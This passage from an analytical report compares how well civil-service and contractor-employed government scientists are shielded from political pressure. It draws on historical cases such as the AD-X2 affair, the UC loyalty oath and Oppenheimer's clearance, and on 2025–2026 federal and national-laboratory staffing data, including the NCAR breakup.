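Condon's successor, Allen Astin, lost his job over a test result. Jess Ritchie, a businessman in Oakland, California, sold a powder called AD-X2 that he said would revive worn-out car batteries. The Bureau's chemists found it was mainly magnesium sulfate and sodium sulfate, a mixture they had tested in other products for decades without seeing any benefit. In June 1952 they tested it again on batteries Ritchie had approved. According to Physics Today's *The Astin Case*, they coded the battery cells so that the testers did not know which contained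 the powder, and again they found no benefit. Ritchie complained that they had not followed the procedure he recommended.

The Post Office barred Ritchie's company from the mails for fraud on February 24, 1953, a month after President Eisenhower took office. The new secretary of commerce, Sinclair Weeks, had sat on the board of a company that used and liked AD-X2. The postmaster general suspended the order three days later at Weeks's request.

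Weeks had an assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, who had run a fountain pen company, supervise the Bureau. On March 4 Sheaffer stopped the Bureau from giving the public any information on battery additives. On March 24 he told Astin that Weeks wanted him to resign. Weeks then told a Senate committee that he was "not a man of science" but thought the Bureau had failed to be objective, because its scientists "discount entirely the play of the market place."

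Astin had no formal protection. NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's official history, explains that the director served at the pleasure of the president and that civil service rules did not apply to the post. Custom had protected earlier directors, since administrations had treated the job as a professional one and had never asked a director to resign, but Weeks seems to have regarded Astin as one more holdover to replace. A director without formal protection is still a weak point in a technical agency, which is one reason to look closely at the recent leadership changes at the federal AI testing center.

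Two kinds of outside pressure made Weeks retreat. The first came from the Bureau's staff, as many as 400 of whom threatened to quit. NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957* puts the military's share of the Bureau's budget at 80 percent in fiscal year 1952, during the Korean War, so a walkout would have disrupted military work as well as the study of batteries. W. S. Hinman, who oversaw the Bureau's weapons work, warned on April 13 that any disturbance in one area would set back the country's guided missile program. He expected his staff to accept the high salaries that industry, which was short of scientists that year, kept offering them. The threat was believable because the staff could easily find other work, whatever their protection against dismissal.

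The second kind of pressure came from the National Academy of Sciences, a private society of leading researchers that advises the government. Astin had proposed an Academy review in early March but received no answer. After the newspapers turned against Weeks, he needed the review more than Astin did. He asked the Academy to judge how the Bureau had handled AD-X2, but its president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed on during the review. On April 17, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect, Weeks gave in, but insisted that the arrangement was temporary.

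Martin (2025), a historian of science, found that Bronk's allies on the Bureau's visiting committee, the outside scientists who review its work each year, had doubted that Astin was the right director. They considered using the dispute to install someone they preferred, but united behind him when they saw that the independence of government science was at stake.

Weeks announced on August 21 that Astin would remain, so the Academy's published findings, which came later, cannot have caused him to reverse himself. NIST dates the initial findings of one Academy committee, which examined the Bureau's work as a whole, to late July and its formal report to October 15. The review probably did more by delaying the dismissal until tempers cooled and by giving Weeks a respectable reason to change his mind. The Academy eventually upheld both the Bureau's tests and its conduct, and Astin stayed until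 he retired in 1969.

The director fared better than the test result, which Commerce officials tried to suppress. They told the head of the Bureau's publications office to burn the Bureau's circular on battery additives, then settled for impounding the copies. The Bureau's chief photographer copied the underlying data in case it disappeared. The department also began to require advance approval for new publication projects. NIST found no sign that anyone ever lifted the ban on the battery publications. A stamp on the Bureau's fullest account, the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), shows that NIST approved it for public release in October 2015, although the restriction may have been routine for reports of that type.

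The Post Office, meanwhile, permanently dropped its fraud order, saying it could not prove that Ritchie had meant to deceive anyone. It also cited the Senate committee's view that nobody had settled whether AD-X2 worked. Martin concludes that the scientists' victory was political and that the strength of their evidence did not decide it.

There is a little evidence that ordinary civil servants were safer than their director. Walter Hamer, who led the section that tested AD-X2 and testified against it, kept his post until he retired in 1970. This fits the theory that tenure protects staff, but nobody appears to have tried to remove him, so his protection may never have been tested. Job security may also have made it easier for hundreds of staff to protest openly.

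### The University of California loyalty oath

The University of California ran the Berkeley Radiation Laboratory (now Berkeley Lab) and Los Alamos for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and employed their scientists. In spring 1949 California legislators were considering an anticommunist oath for all state employees. The university's president, Robert Sproul, tried to preempt them by proposing that the university adopt its own. The regents, who govern the university, agreed to require employees to swear that they did not belong to the Communist Party, in addition to taking the usual oath to support the constitution.

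*Panofsky agonistes* (Jackson, 2009) describes the fight that followed. Many professors who had no Communist ties refused to sign because they thought the oath violated tenure and academic freedom. In April 1950 the regents accepted a compromise that gave refusers a hearing before a faculty committee. On June 23 they voted to dismiss 157 employees and keep 62 other faculty members who had not signed. In August they repudiated the compromise, and they eventually fired 31 faculty members. A faculty committee counted at least 110 professors lost to the university by March 1951, according to The Harvard Crimson's *University of California Has Lost 110*.

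Berkeley's physics department and the Radiation Laboratory shared many people, and both lost physicists. The regents fired Gian-Carlo Wick and Harold Lewis. Geoffrey Chew and Howard Wilcox resigned on principle, and Jack Steinberger left the laboratory after a year. Jackson also counts Robert Serber among the losses, but Crease (2009), in *Berkeley loyalty oath tested politics, fear—not loyalty*, replies that Serber signed the oath and left mainly because of a rift between two of his colleagues.

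The most damaging departure may have been Wolfgang Panofsky's. He was a young physicist who built accelerators at the laboratory, and he had signed the oath but decided to leave after the dismissals. The laboratory's director, Ernest Lawrence, sent him to hear the regents' case from John Francis Neylan, who led the hard-liners. Neylan talked for two hours but failed to persuade him. Panofsky moved to Stanford and in 1961 founded the accelerator laboratory now called SLAC, which Stanford runs for the Energy Department. Berkeley lost him, but the government kept his services because it had more than one contractor.

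Almost no one at Los Alamos resisted the oath. In a 2009 letter to Physics Today, the physicist Kenneth Ford recalled that only about 2 of some 3,000 staff members declined to sign, including himself. The laboratory's director told Ford that he shared his misgivings but would have to dismiss him if he did not sign, so Ford signed. The other man, John Manley, left for a university post. Ford learned decades later that Manley had already accepted it. In reply, Jackson suggested that the laboratory was harsher because its staff had no equivalent of the hearings that the professors had negotiated. If so, laboratory scientists were subject to the oath because they worked for the university, but they lacked the faculty's means of resisting it.

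In April 1951, a state appeals court ordered the university to reinstate those who had refused the oath, as FoundSF's *UC Berkeley* recounts. California's Supreme Court did the same on October 17, 1952, but few of the dismissed professors came back. The Supreme Court held that the legislature had already taken over the subject of loyalty oaths, leaving the regents no power to impose their own. It did not declare such oaths improper, and a 1950 state law already required a similar one from all California public employees. Free Speech Movement Archives' *The Loyalty Oath at the University of California* calls the grounds for the ruling ironic.

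The case does not fit the distance theory well. The contractor stood between its scientists and the federal government, but it also answered to state politicians in Sacramento, and it tried to placate them before they had passed any law. It also responded to Congress. The House committee that had attacked Condon opened hearings on the Radiation Laboratory in September 1949, and by December the regents had fired a physics teaching assistant whom the committee had called as a witness, without needing an order from any federal official.

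### J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos during World War II. In 1949 he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. By 1953 he ran the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research center in Princeton, and advised the commission as a consultant. That year Lewis Strauss, who had wanted the hydrogen bomb and distrusted Oppenheimer, became the commission's chairman.

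In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance and gave him a list of charges. Most concerned his ties to Communist friends and relatives before and during the war, which officials had known about for years. One concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He could have resigned quietly, but he asked for a hearing, the only formal protection he had.

The hearing ran from April 12 to May 6, 1954, before a three-person panel chosen by the commission. The commission's lawyer could use classified files that Oppenheimer's lawyer, who had no clearance, could not see. The FBI had also been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The panel found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed, four to one, on June 29, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

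The commission could have stopped using his advice by letting the contract lapse or not calling on him, so the timing suggests that it wanted more than that. Without a clearance, he also could not advise any other part of the government on secret matters. It is harder to establish whether he was punished for his views on the bomb. The commission's majority based its decision on his character and associations, and his advice had mixed technical judgments with moral and strategic ones.

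Oppenheimer kept his job at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton after losing his security clearance in 1954, even though Strauss was a trustee there, because the job did not require a clearance. A weapons designer at Los Alamos would have lost the job along with the clearance. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm voided the 1954 decision because the process had been unfair.

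### *NASA v. Nelson*

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena, California, builds and operates robotic spacecraft. NASA owns it, and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) runs it and employs its staff. For decades those staff did not need the background checks required of NASA's civil servants. In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered a common standard for identification badges at federal sites, and the government extended the checks to contractors' employees who needed long-term access.

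NASA wrote the requirement into Caltech's contract in 2007. According to the federal appeals court, Caltech opposed the change at first, but then went further than NASA's modification required and decided to treat anyone who failed to obtain a badge as having resigned. Twenty-eight employees sued, including long-serving scientists and engineers. The government classed none of their jobs as sensitive. They objected to a question about treatment for recent drug use and to a form that asked former employers, landlords and other references for any adverse information about the employees, including their "mental or emotional stability."

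The appeals court sided with the employees, but in January 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against them without dissent. Justice Alito assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some personal information, but held that the questions were reasonable and that federal privacy law limited what the government could do with the answers. The employees had argued that the government had less right to question contract staff than its own employees. The Court rejected this because contract staff did much the same work as civil servants and had similar access to federal buildings.

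The case matters because it confirmed that a federal agency can set conditions on entering the laboratory. A contractor's employee who will not meet them can lose her job even if she never handles classified information. The case is not an example of politicization, because no one showed that NASA was using the checks to punish a finding or a political opinion.

### How clearances and badges reach contractor staff

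If the Energy Department ordered a contractor's scientist off its work because of a finding, the order would arouse suspicion. A clearance decision arouses less because officials can present it as a security matter. The employer then usually has to remove the scientist from the work, since someone who isn't allowed to see classified documents can't do it.

In 1953 the secretary of the navy withdrew the security clearance of William Greene, general manager of a company that made equipment for the Navy, partly because of statements from informants whom Greene never got to question. The company let him go, and he could not find another job as an aeronautical engineer. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorized the government to take away a man's livelihood by such a procedure. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an order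 that gave contractors' employees a hearing and a qualified right to cross-examine witnesses. The clearance disputes of Oppenheimer and Condon took place before the order.

Civil servants whose jobs require a clearance are not much safer than contractor employees, even though the dismissal rules suggest they would be. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that when an agency removes an employee who has lost a clearance, the Merit Systems Protection Board may review whether the agency followed the required steps, but not whether it was right to deny the clearance. A scientist past probation therefore loses the most valuable part of her appeal, which is making the agency prove its reasons.

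Whether a scientist works for a contractor or the government matters more in unclassified research, where a contractor's scientist can face two tests, one from the government and one from her employer. The university's oath applied to people the AEC had already cleared for secret work. A contractor can also make a federal demand harsher, as Caltech did when it treated a missing badge as a resignation. A civil servant has to satisfy only the government, although recent loyalty questions in federal hiring show that this can also be demanding.

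### Why famous cases cannot give rates

These cases are very weak evidence that the civil service is safer, even though Astin, a federal official, got his job back and the contractor staff mostly lost. Comparing the risks would require figures that nobody kept on how many scientists of each kind produced unwelcome results or held unwelcome views, and how many of those suffered for it.

The people in these cases were also unusual. Condon and Astin held the same post, which was the most exposed to political pressure in their agency and was not covered by civil service rules, so their cases are little evidence of how a bench scientist past probation would fare. Oppenheimer was among the best-known scientists in the world. Four of the five disputes took place within a few years, when fear of communism was intense and scientists were scarce. Only the AD-X2 affair began with a laboratory result.

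People who resisted are also overrepresented among the well-known cases. Ford gave in at Los Alamos within one conversation, and the episode is known because he wrote to a magazine 59 years later. Some of the roughly 3,000 others who signed may have had the same misgivings and never mentioned them. Officials can also keep quiet. Wang notes that scientists learned only in 1969 that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had regularly rejected people for advisory panels and Public Health Service posts because they had joined civil rights or antiwar protests. Those rejections may have affected more scientists than any of the famous cases, and most of the people rejected never became well known for it.

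## Staffing records from 2025 and 2026: hiring freezes, layoffs and resignations

Staffing records cover everyone an agency employs, including scientists who never make the news, so they can be used to calculate rates of layoffs and resignations. The years 2025 and 2026 are useful because the second Trump administration set out to shrink the federal workforce and also proposed deep cuts to contractor research. Federal and contractor scientists came under pressure from the same officials at the same time, but under different rules.

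### The hiring freeze

President Trump froze federal hiring on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. His memorandum, *Hiring Freeze* (Federal Register, 2025), barred agencies from filling any civilian job that was vacant at noon that day and from creating new ones. The freeze applied regardless of a program's funding source, so NIST could not use customer fees to hire new staff.

The freeze did not apply to the armed forces or to jobs in immigration enforcement, national security or public safety, and the director of OPM could grant other exemptions. Agencies could also still hire political appointees, so an administration could keep adding people it chose while a laboratory chief waited to replace a retired physicist. The freeze was supposed to end for most agencies within about three months, once the White House budget office drew up a plan for a smaller workforce. The president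 extended it instead, and by February 2026 it had no end date.

The freeze spared laboratories that already had contractors, so the University of California could still hire for Berkeley Lab, but it gave other agencies little room to copy that arrangement. The memorandum prohibited contracting outside the government "to circumvent the intent of this memorandum," and the White House's *Extension of Hiring Freeze* repeated the ban. Whether a contract is allowed therefore depends on its purpose. An agreement that has funded a laboratory for decades is plainly not an evasion, but a NIST manager who could not fill a vacancy and then paid a company to supply someone for the same job would have trouble explaining it.

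### How a federal agency chooses whom to lay off

A reduction in force (RIF) is the formal federal layoff procedure. An agency must use it when it eliminates jobs because it is short of money or work or is reorganizing. The agency defines the part of the organization where layoffs will happen, groups jobs whose holders could easily swap, and ranks the employees in each group. It lays off the lowest-ranked employees first, generally with 60 days' written notice, which it can shorten to 30 if OPM agrees.

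In 2025, agencies still ranked employees for layoffs by type of appointment, then by veterans' preference, then by years in government, with good performance ratings counted as extra years. *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force* (Kupor, 2026) puts performance first for layoff notices issued on or after September 2, 2026. Each of an employee's three most recent ratings earns seven points for "outstanding," five for the next level, three for "fully successful" and none below that. Veterans get three or five more points. Type of appointment and length of service only break ties.

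The change can be large. For example, a chemist with 25 years at NIST and three ratings of "fully successful" would have nine points. A colleague who has just finished probation and has a single rating, "outstanding," would have 21, because that rating is counted three times. If neither is a veteran, the chemist would be laid off first.

The risk of politicization depends on who controls the layoff ranking. Nobody can change the date a scientist joined the government, but her managers write her ratings, and they report to presidential appointees. The legal advocacy group Democracy Forward published a comment on the draft rule arguing that Congress wanted objective layoff procedures to limit favoritism and pretext. FEDmanager's *OPM Releases New Guidance as It Plans to Take Over Certain Employee* gives OPM's side. Kupor wrote that the new system would give "real weight to recent performance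 ratings," but conceded that it works only if the ratings are honest. OPM says it has taken steps to keep them accurate. The old ranking could force an agency to lay off its best young researchers, but it was harder to rig.

Two other provisions could matter more to a small technical unit. An agency that abolishes every job in a unit within 180 days does not have to rank anyone, so the ranking protects a scientist only if part of her group survives. An official who wanted to end a line of research could close the whole group, but would need OPM's approval to redraw the group's boundaries for that purpose within 90 days of the layoff notices. The new rules also leave employees on initial probation out of the ranking, so an agency can lay them off, or keep them while it lays off someone more senior. Employees who think the agency broke these rules now appeal to OPM instead of the independent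 board.

### How a laboratory contractor lays people off

No federal ranking applies at a contractor-operated laboratory, so the contractor decides whom to keep. The Department of Energy (DOE) controls the size of the layoff. DOE's *Labor Standards Compliance, Contractor Labor Relations, and Contractor Workforce Restructuring Programs* (2014), an order the department has since revised, requires a contractor to submit a plan if it intends to lay off 100 or more people within any 12 months. An under secretary or a designee has ten business days to approve the plan or ask for more information. The department must then notify Congress before anyone announces the layoff.

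DOE's *Contractor Workforce Restructuring* (2019), a letter to the officials who administer the contracts, raised the threshold from 50 as part of the first Trump administration's campaign against regulation. Contractors now only have to notify the department of buyouts, in which staff volunteer to leave in return for severance pay, if they offer no more than the contract allows.

Contractor employees get less certain warning of layoffs than federal staff do. At nuclear weapons sites, the law calls for 120 days' notice of a large change in the workforce if the department has no general layoff plan in place. Elsewhere, the main federal statute on mass layoffs requires 60 days' notice, but usually only when an employer cuts 500 jobs at a site, or at least 50 that make up a third of the staff. A large laboratory can lay off a hundred scientists without meeting either threshold. A contractor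 also needs permission from the secretary or deputy secretary to give departing staff more than two weeks' pay in place of notice.

The approval rule lets the department veto large layoffs, which could protect staff if officials wanted to. Although the rule doesn't let the department order layoffs, it hardly needs that power because it can withdraw the money.

### Federal losses

*Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) uses OPM's published data to calculate how many people each science agency lost after January 2025. The number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell 12 percent in one year, compared with 8 percent over the whole period from 1998 to 2024.

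| Agency | Fall in staff during 2025 | Share of departures through deferred resignation | Completed RIF layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | Over 30% | Over 50% | 4 |
| National Institutes of Health | About 20% | Under 20% | 807 |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | About 20% | Under 20% | 0 |
| U.S. Geological Survey | About 20% | Over 50% | 0 |
| NIST | 17% | About 11% | 0 |
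| Department of Energy | 15% | Over 50% | 0 |
| NASA | 12% (24% once January 2026 is included) | 63% | 13 |
| All civilian agencies | About 10% | About half | Not compared |

In 2025, the administration offered most federal employees a deferred resignation program. Those who accepted stopped working but kept their full salaries until September 30, or until December 31 if they could retire by then. At the science agencies in Zhang's count, about 5,000 of the more than 15,000 people who left in 2025 had accepted the offer.

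NASA's recorded staff loss rose from 12 to 24 percent when OPM added a single month of data, which shows how much the date of a count matters. The program accounted for 95 percent of the additional departures. Of the more than 4,300 people NASA expected to lose, over 3,300, or about 77 percent, had accepted the offer.

The 824 completed formal layoffs (RIFs) in the table make up about 5 percent of the departures. Nearly all were at the National Institutes of Health, where many of those laid off worked in contracting, writing and public affairs. The administration sought more. It told agencies to plan "large-scale" RIFs by March 2025 and asked for similar plans again before the government shutdown that October. During the shutdown, the Energy, Commerce and Health departments issued about 1,300 layoff notices. A court temporarily blocked them, and the law that reopened the government then suspended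 them until February 13, 2026.

These numbers give the tenure theory some support. Officials who clearly wanted large layoffs completed none at NIST or the Energy Department in 2025. The staff still shrank, because the protections restrict only what an agency may do to employees, who remain free to leave. Officials can pay employees to leave, say publicly that layoffs are coming, and decline to replace those who go. The deferred resignation offer worked well for shrinking a whole agency but was poorly suited to punishing a particular scientist, who could simply refuse it.

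Probationary employees had less choice. A court eventually ruled that the mass firings of early 2025 were illegal but did not order reinstatement for many of those affected. Some people were fired and rehired more than once. Others were formally reinstated but kept on leave, in a few cases until December. This is roughly what the tenure theory predicts for staff without full protection, and it shows that a later court victory does not fully make up for losing the job.

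The number of scientists removed by the firings is uncertain because OPM redacted part of the data. For the Energy Department, the data show 116 employees in the physical sciences with less than a year of service in 2024 and only 12 in 2025. However, the length of service of more than 200 others is redacted, so the true number for 2025 could be much higher. Even an accurate figure would combine the effects of firings and a hiring freeze. A freeze alone would nearly empty the first-year group within twelve months, because earlier recruits would pass one year of service and no one would replace them.

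NIST lost more than 700 people, but only about 80 took deferred resignation and none left through a RIF. The other 620 or so retired, resigned in the ordinary way, reached the end of a temporary appointment or lost their jobs during probation, and the published figures do not separate these groups. Some may not have been laboratory staff. A loss of 700 people, or 17 percent, implies a starting workforce of around 4,000, well above the 3,309 permanent positions in NIST's budget request, which excludes the office that distributes semiconductor subsidies. OPM's count probably includes that office, in which case part of the decline took place there.

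Other agency totals also combine researchers with other staff. The science agencies lost thousands of engineers and scientists, but their largest losses were in administration and program management. The Energy Department's 15 percent figure includes federal scientists at the National Energy Technology Laboratory as well as lawyers, accountants and procurement officers in Washington. The 12 percent decline among federal physical scientists is probably a better comparison for laboratory researchers.

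### Losses at the contractor-operated laboratories

No equivalent of OPM's database covers contractor staff, so the evidence comes mainly from local newspapers and the laboratories' press offices. The best-documented case is the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, which was called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory until December 2025. CPR News' *National Lab of the Rockies, formerly NREL, lays off more than 130* reports that the laboratory laid off at least 114 employees in May 2025 and another 134 in February 2026. Together, the layoffs cut about 7 percent of the laboratory's original staff of over 3,500.

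| Laboratory | What happened | Jobs | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Laboratory of the Rockies | Layoffs, May 2025 and February 2026 | At least 248 | Over 3,500 | About 7% |
| Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Layoffs, October 2025 | About 550 | Somewhat over 5,000 | About 10% |
| Fermilab | Buyout offer, September 2025 | Up to about 200, unofficially | Over 2,000 | Up to 10% |
| Argonne | Buyout offer, August 2025 | Up to 60 | 3,836 | Up to 1.6% |
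| Idaho | Layoffs, early 2026 | Probably under 50 | About 6,000 | Under 1% |
| Berkeley | Layoffs planned for late 2025 | Not announced | About 3,800 | Unknown |

The rows for Argonne and Fermilab, two laboratories near Chicago, show buyout offers, not departures. WTTW News' *Staff Shakeup at Fermilab and Argonne as Buyouts Follow Budgeted Funding Drop* attributes the limit of 60 to an Argonne spokesperson. Fermilab would not confirm a number, and the estimate of 200 comes from unnamed sources and message boards. Fermilab denied that its offer was related to the proposed budget. According to an email to staff, the aim was to match the workforce to national interests such as artificial intelligence and quantum science.

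Some layoffs at contractor laboratories predate the administration, and a laboratory can evidently lose a tenth of its staff without any politician intending to harm it. Fermilab laid off about 2.5 percent of its staff in November 2024 to close a budget gap. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory cut hundreds of jobs in each of two rounds during 2024, when funding for its mission to bring back rock samples from Mars became uncertain. Its director said the October 2025 layoffs were part of a reorganization and not a result of the government shutdown.

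The operator of the Idaho National Laboratory, the country's main center for nuclear energy research, laid off some employees, probably fewer than 50. East Idaho News' *Another DOE contractor at INL reduces staff by about 50 employees* reports that a different company, which cleans up nuclear waste at the site, lost a similar number of its roughly 1,600 employees through a voluntary program. The Idaho laboratory, which works on a technology the administration favors, had much smaller layoffs than the laboratory in Colorado.

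### What people feared and what happened

The layoffs were far smaller than forecast. In July 2025, Utility Dive relayed reports that the renewable energy laboratory in Colorado might let more than 1,000 people go and that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Washington State, was considering about 1,100 layoffs. Both forecasts followed from the president's 2026 budget request, which would have cut the Colorado laboratory from $686 million to $299 million (56 percent) and Pacific Northwest from $829 million to $548 million (34 percent).

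The forecast loss of a thousand jobs would have been more than a quarter of the Colorado laboratory's staff. After the forecast, the laboratory laid off 134 people in February 2026, about an eighth of that number. The 114 who left in May, before the forecast appeared, should not count toward it. The Pacific Northwest estimate came from a group that included former employees, and that laboratory had not announced it as a plan.

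Berkeley's director, Michael Witherell, also expected cuts, telling staff in a video that they were "unavoidable" given the outlook for the 2026 budget (Marshall, 2025, *‘Unavoidable’ layoffs coming to DOE lab*). The laboratory was planning layoffs by October, before Congress had decided on the lab's funding.

A budget request can therefore lead to layoffs and resignations even if Congress never adopts it. A contractor that expects less money has good reason to cut staff early, and its researchers have good reason to start looking for work. The termination letter that some Colorado staff received in February 2026 listed "continued budget uncertainty" among the reasons. A federal scientist faces the same uncertainty, but her agency would have to go through a RIF before laying her off because of it.

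When reporters asked about the forecasts, an Energy Department spokesperson said that contractors run most of the laboratories and make their own personnel decisions. This was only partly true, because each of the two Colorado layoffs involved more than 100 people and so needed the department's approval under its own order. Employing scientists through contractors can also help politicians, because it lets a department that sets the budget and approves the layoffs describe them as someone else's decision.

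### Why the two sets of figures are not directly comparable

The Energy Department's 15 percent and the Colorado laboratory's 7 percent measure different things, so they can't establish that contractor staff were twice as safe. The 15 percent is the net decline in federal headcount, counting all departures and hires, while the 7 percent counts only layoffs. The laboratory was free to replace the researchers who retired or took other jobs during those months, but if it did not, its headcount fell by more than 7 percent.

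At the federal science agencies, new hires in 2025 made up no more than 2 percent of the workforce, while departures ranged from 7 to 30 percent. In a normal year, an agency replaces most of the employees who retire. Some of the 2025 departures were therefore ordinary turnover that the hiring freeze turned into permanent staff losses.

Counting only involuntary job losses reverses the comparison. The Energy Department and NIST completed no RIFs in 2025, so their involuntary losses were mainly probationary employees. The Colorado laboratory and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory together laid off about 800 people, some of whom had presumably worked there for many years. In 2025, the civil service was probably the safer employer for experienced scientists who wanted to stay, while the contractor was probably safer for recent hires and for groups that needed to recruit.

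Headcounts also count every departure equally. Deferred resignation appealed most to people who were close to retirement or could easily find another job, and in a technical field those with other job options may include the best researchers. It may also have attracted people who were tired of the work and whose departure did little harm. OPM's data include occupation and length of service but not ability, so they cannot show which effect was stronger.

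The statistics omit posts that were never filled, so a laboratory group that lost no one in 2025 but could not hire the two specialists it needed appears unaffected. This omission matters most for young organizations, such as the federal AI testing center, whose plans depend on growth.

### The same agency with two workforces

Comparing federal and contractor staff within one agency removes some of these difficulties. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent part of the Energy Department, looks after the country's nuclear weapons. It has fewer than 2,000 federal employees, who mostly oversee the work of tens of thousands of contractor employees at places such as Los Alamos.

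In February 2025 the Energy Department fired many of the NNSA's probationary employees as part of the government-wide campaign. Press reports put the number at 300 or more, while the department said it was under 50. After an outcry over the risk to nuclear safety, officials reversed nearly all of the dismissals within days, though they struggled to reach the people they had fired. The contractors' new recruits were not dismissed because they had no federal probation to serve, which fits the distance theory well. The episode also shows how little thought a mass dismissal can involve. Officials were probably not trying to remove particular experts, since they fired employees in bulk and then quickly tried to bring them back.

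The government shutdown that began on October 1, 2025, offers a second comparison between federal and contractor staff. Nuclear Newswire's *NNSA furloughs 1,400 employees, pays contractors until end of month* (2025) reports that on October 20 the NNSA furloughed 1,400 federal employees, 78 percent of its federal staff, and had 400 work without pay. It was the first furlough in the agency's 25-year history. Fortune (2025) confirms that thousands of contractor employees kept working.

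The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico kept running during the 2025 furloughs, although the federal offices that supervise their contractors were nearly empty. ExchangeMonitor's *House Dems “urgently demand” end to furloughs as labs send workers home* (2025) cites local reports that 152 federal employees at the two sites went home (92 percent) and 14 remained.

The reason was mostly that Congress pays for federal staff and contractors from separate accounts, and money for contractors can often last beyond the year in which Congress provides it. According to an NNSA document described in ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), the account for federal salaries had run out, while contractor-run sites could operate through October and possibly longer. Officials also used some discretion. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright telling reporters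 that the department had managed "to do some gymnastics and stretch it further for the contractors."

Twenty-six members of the House wrote that the NNSA's furloughs looked "politically motivated," since the agency had never furloughed anyone in earlier shutdowns. But the NNSA had no funding gap during the longest of those shutdowns, in 2018 and 2019, because Congress had already funded the Energy Department for the year. The lack of money for salaries explains the furloughs without any political motive, but not why the agency judged only 400 people essential.

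The contractors' advantage was also temporary. A 2019 law guarantees federal employees back pay once a shutdown ends, but contractor employees have no such guarantee. They would have been worse off if the shutdown had outlasted the money officials had stretched for them.

In a third comparison, NASA had lost 24 percent of its civil servants by January 2026, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had laid off about 10 percent of its staff. Most of the civil servants who left had accepted an offer to leave, while most of the laboratory's departing staff had no choice. Which group fared better therefore depends on whether one counts the staff who remain or those who were forced out.

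### Cuts aimed at a subject

The civilian government's workforce shrank by 10 percent overall. NIST's decline was 7 percentage points greater, but agencies differ in so many ways that the gap is weak evidence that anyone singled NIST out. Evidence that a cut targeted a particular subject has to come from other sources, such as budget patterns or officials' statements.

Both signs are present in Colorado. The president's budget would have cut funding for the laboratory from the department's efficiency and renewable energy office from $589 million to $268 million, and ended that office's funding for nearly all the other laboratories. Marshall (2026), in *DOE renewable lab slashes 134 jobs*, quotes the laboratory as attributing the layoffs to funding levels and "alignment with DOE priorities." When the department renamed the laboratory, an assistant secretary said that the government was "no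 longer picking and choosing energy sources."

That is a change of priorities, and the layoff figures do not show that officials were using the budget to stop unwelcome findings about renewable energy. It is unclear whether those laid off worked on renewable energy, since the February cuts included both research and operations staff. However, Wright told senators in June 2025 that the laboratories should "get the political science, not the real science," out of their work, which suggests that he objected to some of the research itself, though he did not say which.

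The evidence of motive is much stronger for the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), which studies weather and climate in Boulder, Colorado. NCAR is an FFRDC sponsored by the National Science Foundation. The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a nonprofit consortium of 129 colleges and universities, has run it since 1960. UCAR employs close to 1,400 people (Henson, 2026, *The Future Of NCAR Remains Highly Uncertain*), some of whom work on other programs.

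On December 16, 2025, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, announced on social media that the foundation would break up NCAR. Nobody had told NCAR or UCAR beforehand. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2026) places the announcement during a dispute between President Trump and Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who had refused to release a former county clerk convicted in connection with the 2020 election. The day before the announcement, Trump had called Polis "weak and pathetic." A senior White House official linked the breakup to the dispute, saying that Coloradans might be better served if their governor wanted to work with the president.

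The quarrel cannot be the whole explanation, because the budget office had been considering a breakup since November. Internal emails suggest that the research was another motive. AIP's FYI reports that budget office staff wrote on December 17 about "taking action against" climate change research at two of NCAR's units. This is unusually direct evidence that officials were targeting a subject, since a plan to save money would not normally be described in those words.

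The foundation took its first concrete step on February 4, 2026, when its acting chief of staff ordered the transfer of NCAR's supercomputing center in Wyoming to another operator, with the University of Wyoming as the intended recipient. The foundation had identified no fault in how UCAR ran the center. When NCAR's director and UCAR's leaders asked an official for the reason, he replied, "Because NSF has said so." In January, the foundation had invited public comments on NCAR's future, with a deadline of March 13, more than a month after the transfer order. It eventually received about 2,500 comments and admitted in court that it had not yet properly considered them.

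Staff began to leave before the transfer took place. Over four months, UCAR lost eight specialists who worked directly with the supercomputers. The operation has about 60 full-time staff, so it lost 13 percent of them if all eight came from that group. Four said they left because of uncertainty about the organization's future, and one of those four specifically blamed the transfer. There were no layoffs, so a record of dismissals would not include these departures, but three critical support posts were still empty when UCAR went to court.

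UCAR sued the foundation, and on June 1 the judge blocked the transfer while the case continued. UCAR could take its sponsor to court over the fate of a whole facility because it is a separate legal body with its own lawyers, an advantage of the contractor arrangement that the distance theory does not emphasize. NIST cannot sue the Commerce Department. Federal employees and their unions can sue over firings, as they did in 2025, but would find it harder to challenge a decision to give their laboratory's work to somebody else.

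*Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer* (Zhang, 2026) describes the transfer as a major part of the breakup, but the order did not cover the rest. On August 20, the Environmental Defense Fund filed its own suit against the closure of NCAR. The group argues that the administration has no authority to shut the center, according to *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research* (Clark, 2026). *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center* (SEJ, 2026) reports that the group also called the decision "politically motivated."

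## Statistical studies of job protection and political turnover

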